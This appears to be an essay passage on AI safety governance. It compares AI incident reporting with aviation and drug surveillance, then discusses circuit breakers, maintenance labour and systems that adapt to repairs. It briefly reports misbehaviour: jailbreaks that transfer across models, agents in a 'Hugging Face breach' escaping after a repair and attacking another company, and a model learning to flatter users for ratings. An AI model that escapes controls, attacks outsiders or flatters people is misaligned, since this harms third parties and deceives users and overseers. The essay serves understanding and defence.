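Using different models for important checks reduces the risk of a common failure, but models from different suppliers may still share weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, can often work on many other models. If a hospital used one language model to check another, the same input could therefore make both fail. A rule in ordinary code, such as a maximum dose, or a trained person who can work without the system, is a more independent backup.

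### What aviation and medicine had

Confidential reporting in US aviation grew out of a failure to share a warning. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for alerting other airlines.

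The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so pilots send their reports to a body that has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA also waives penalties for some unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots are well placed to report because they are trained to recognise a near miss and their own lives are at stake.

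Drug-safety surveillance deals with harms that the observer may not recognise. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report illnesses that follow treatment, and they don't have to prove that the treatment caused them. In 1999, a US reporting system received 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants who had been given a new rotavirus vaccine. Health authorities suspended the vaccine's use while they investigated. Further studies confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. The reports alone could not have shown that the vaccine was the cause, because some infants develop the condition without it, but investigators could identify which children had received the vaccine and compare them with children who had not.

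| Condition | Aviation reporting | Drug-safety surveillance | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe place to report | A body that cannot punish the reporter | Doctors can report without proving a cause | Reports mostly go to regulators or the company itself |
| An identifiable product | Aircraft type, airport and route | Drug name and often a batch number | The version is often unknown |
| A measure of exposure | Flights and flying hours | Prescriptions or doses | Mostly private company figures |
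| A way to confirm the cause | Flight recorders and expert investigators | Medical records and comparison groups | Incomplete logs that outsiders rarely see |

AI therefore lacks much more than a reporting form, but some of the missing conditions are easy to supply. Every AI product could display a version number that users can copy into a complaint, and an independent body with no power to fine anyone could collect reports of near misses from deployers' staff. Bommasani and colleagues argue that such a reporting system can reveal harms that regulators did not think to specify, but warn that several overlapping systems would tire the people who report.

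A vaccine batch stays the same while investigators study it, but a provider may change an AI system twice in that time. Keeping retired versions available to investigators would help, although it would not recreate the users and tools those versions had when they were in service.

### Controls that already exist

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The familiar controls they list include least privilege, reversible actions, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit. They doubt that training a model to refuse harmful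 requests can be the main defence against misuse. They also expect that a person who must approve every action will start approving them without checking, and Claude Code's approval figures support this prediction.

The broader aim is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, which includes preparing to limit the damage. Suppose the office assistant normally sends ten outside messages a day. A circuit breaker could withdraw its permission to send them after it sends 30 in an hour. This would work without a full specification or a known cause, and it would stop a bug, an attacker or a badly behaved new version in the same way. It limits the size of a failure but doesn't prevent it, so it would not have stopped the single email with the salary file.

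Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to give companies much of their incentive to control AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. They concede that the market worked less well for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. Regulation matters most in cases like this, including hiring tools, where harm is hard to trace because rejected applicants rarely know what went wrong.

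*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, disputes their premise. It argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that superintelligent AI could bring tremendous change. The case for resilience does not depend on settling this dispute. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues for it on the grounds that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

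The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both sides. The agents found a new way out after a repair and attacked another company, which no ordinary tool does. However, they were running without the safeguards OpenAI applies for customers. Familiar controls are worth having, but operators should test them against an agent that is looking for gaps.

### Paying for the work

Controls decay if nobody has time to maintain them. Pendergrast and Pendergrast, in *AI Maintenance as Care, Respect, and Guardianship*, argue that public discussion concentrates on designing AI and correcting disasters, and neglects the upkeep in between. Their cautionary example is PG&E, a power company that had failed for years to inspect and maintain its transmission lines properly. A faulty line probably caused California's 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

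People who earn a few cents a task do much of the work that keeps AI systems going, such as labelling data and rating toxic messages. Pendergrast and Pendergrast want any account of a system's ethics to include these workers' conditions. They also argue that maintainers are often best placed to suggest improvements because they know the system closely. Their essay offers reasons and examples but doesn't measure whether better pay makes AI safer. Still, it would be odd to rely on people to notice subtle faults without giving them the time and standing to report them.

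How a workplace is organised around a tool also affects who can repair it. Ansell's *The AI Two-Step* contrasts workplaces that hide a technology's workings and leave repairs to specialists with workplaces where employees can see how it works and step in. For an AI system, the second approach could mean that a clerk can read the system's trace and suspend one of its permissions, but only engineers can change the model.

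Pendergrast and Pendergrast count shutting down a system as maintenance, which also answers the complaint that upkeep preserves whatever exists, including systems that do harm. A firm could therefore ask at each review whether the system is still worth running, as well as whether it works.

### Systems that adapt to their repairs

Some machine-learning researchers doubt that ordinary engineering is enough, because they regard neural networks as complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems or financial markets. The parts of such a system respond to one another and to attempts at control. A new road built to relieve congestion, for example, may attract enough new drivers to fill it. On this view, engineers cannot simply divide a neural network into separate modules, and a repair may fail because backup components take over the behaviour it was meant to remove.

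ChatGPT's flattery shows how a feedback loop can start. A model trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter them because flattery earns better ratings. This would look like progress to a provider monitoring user satisfaction, so the provider also needs a measure that flattery cannot raise.

The analogy is limited because the parts of a neural network, unlike drivers or animals, have no aims of their own, although the people who use it do. Many of the examples also describe a single intervention that went wrong, whereas maintenance consists of repeated interventions, each informed by the result of the last. A city that finds its new road full, for example, can try a congestion charge. This works only if early mistakes are small enough to survive and the operator can tell what each change did. The objection therefore applies less to small releases, with one change at a time where possible,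 than to any single clever repair.

Where a first mistake could be irreversible, the same researchers suggest that developers consider not building certain systems at all. Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering, since trying to write down a system's safety limits can show that an organisation should not use AI for the task.
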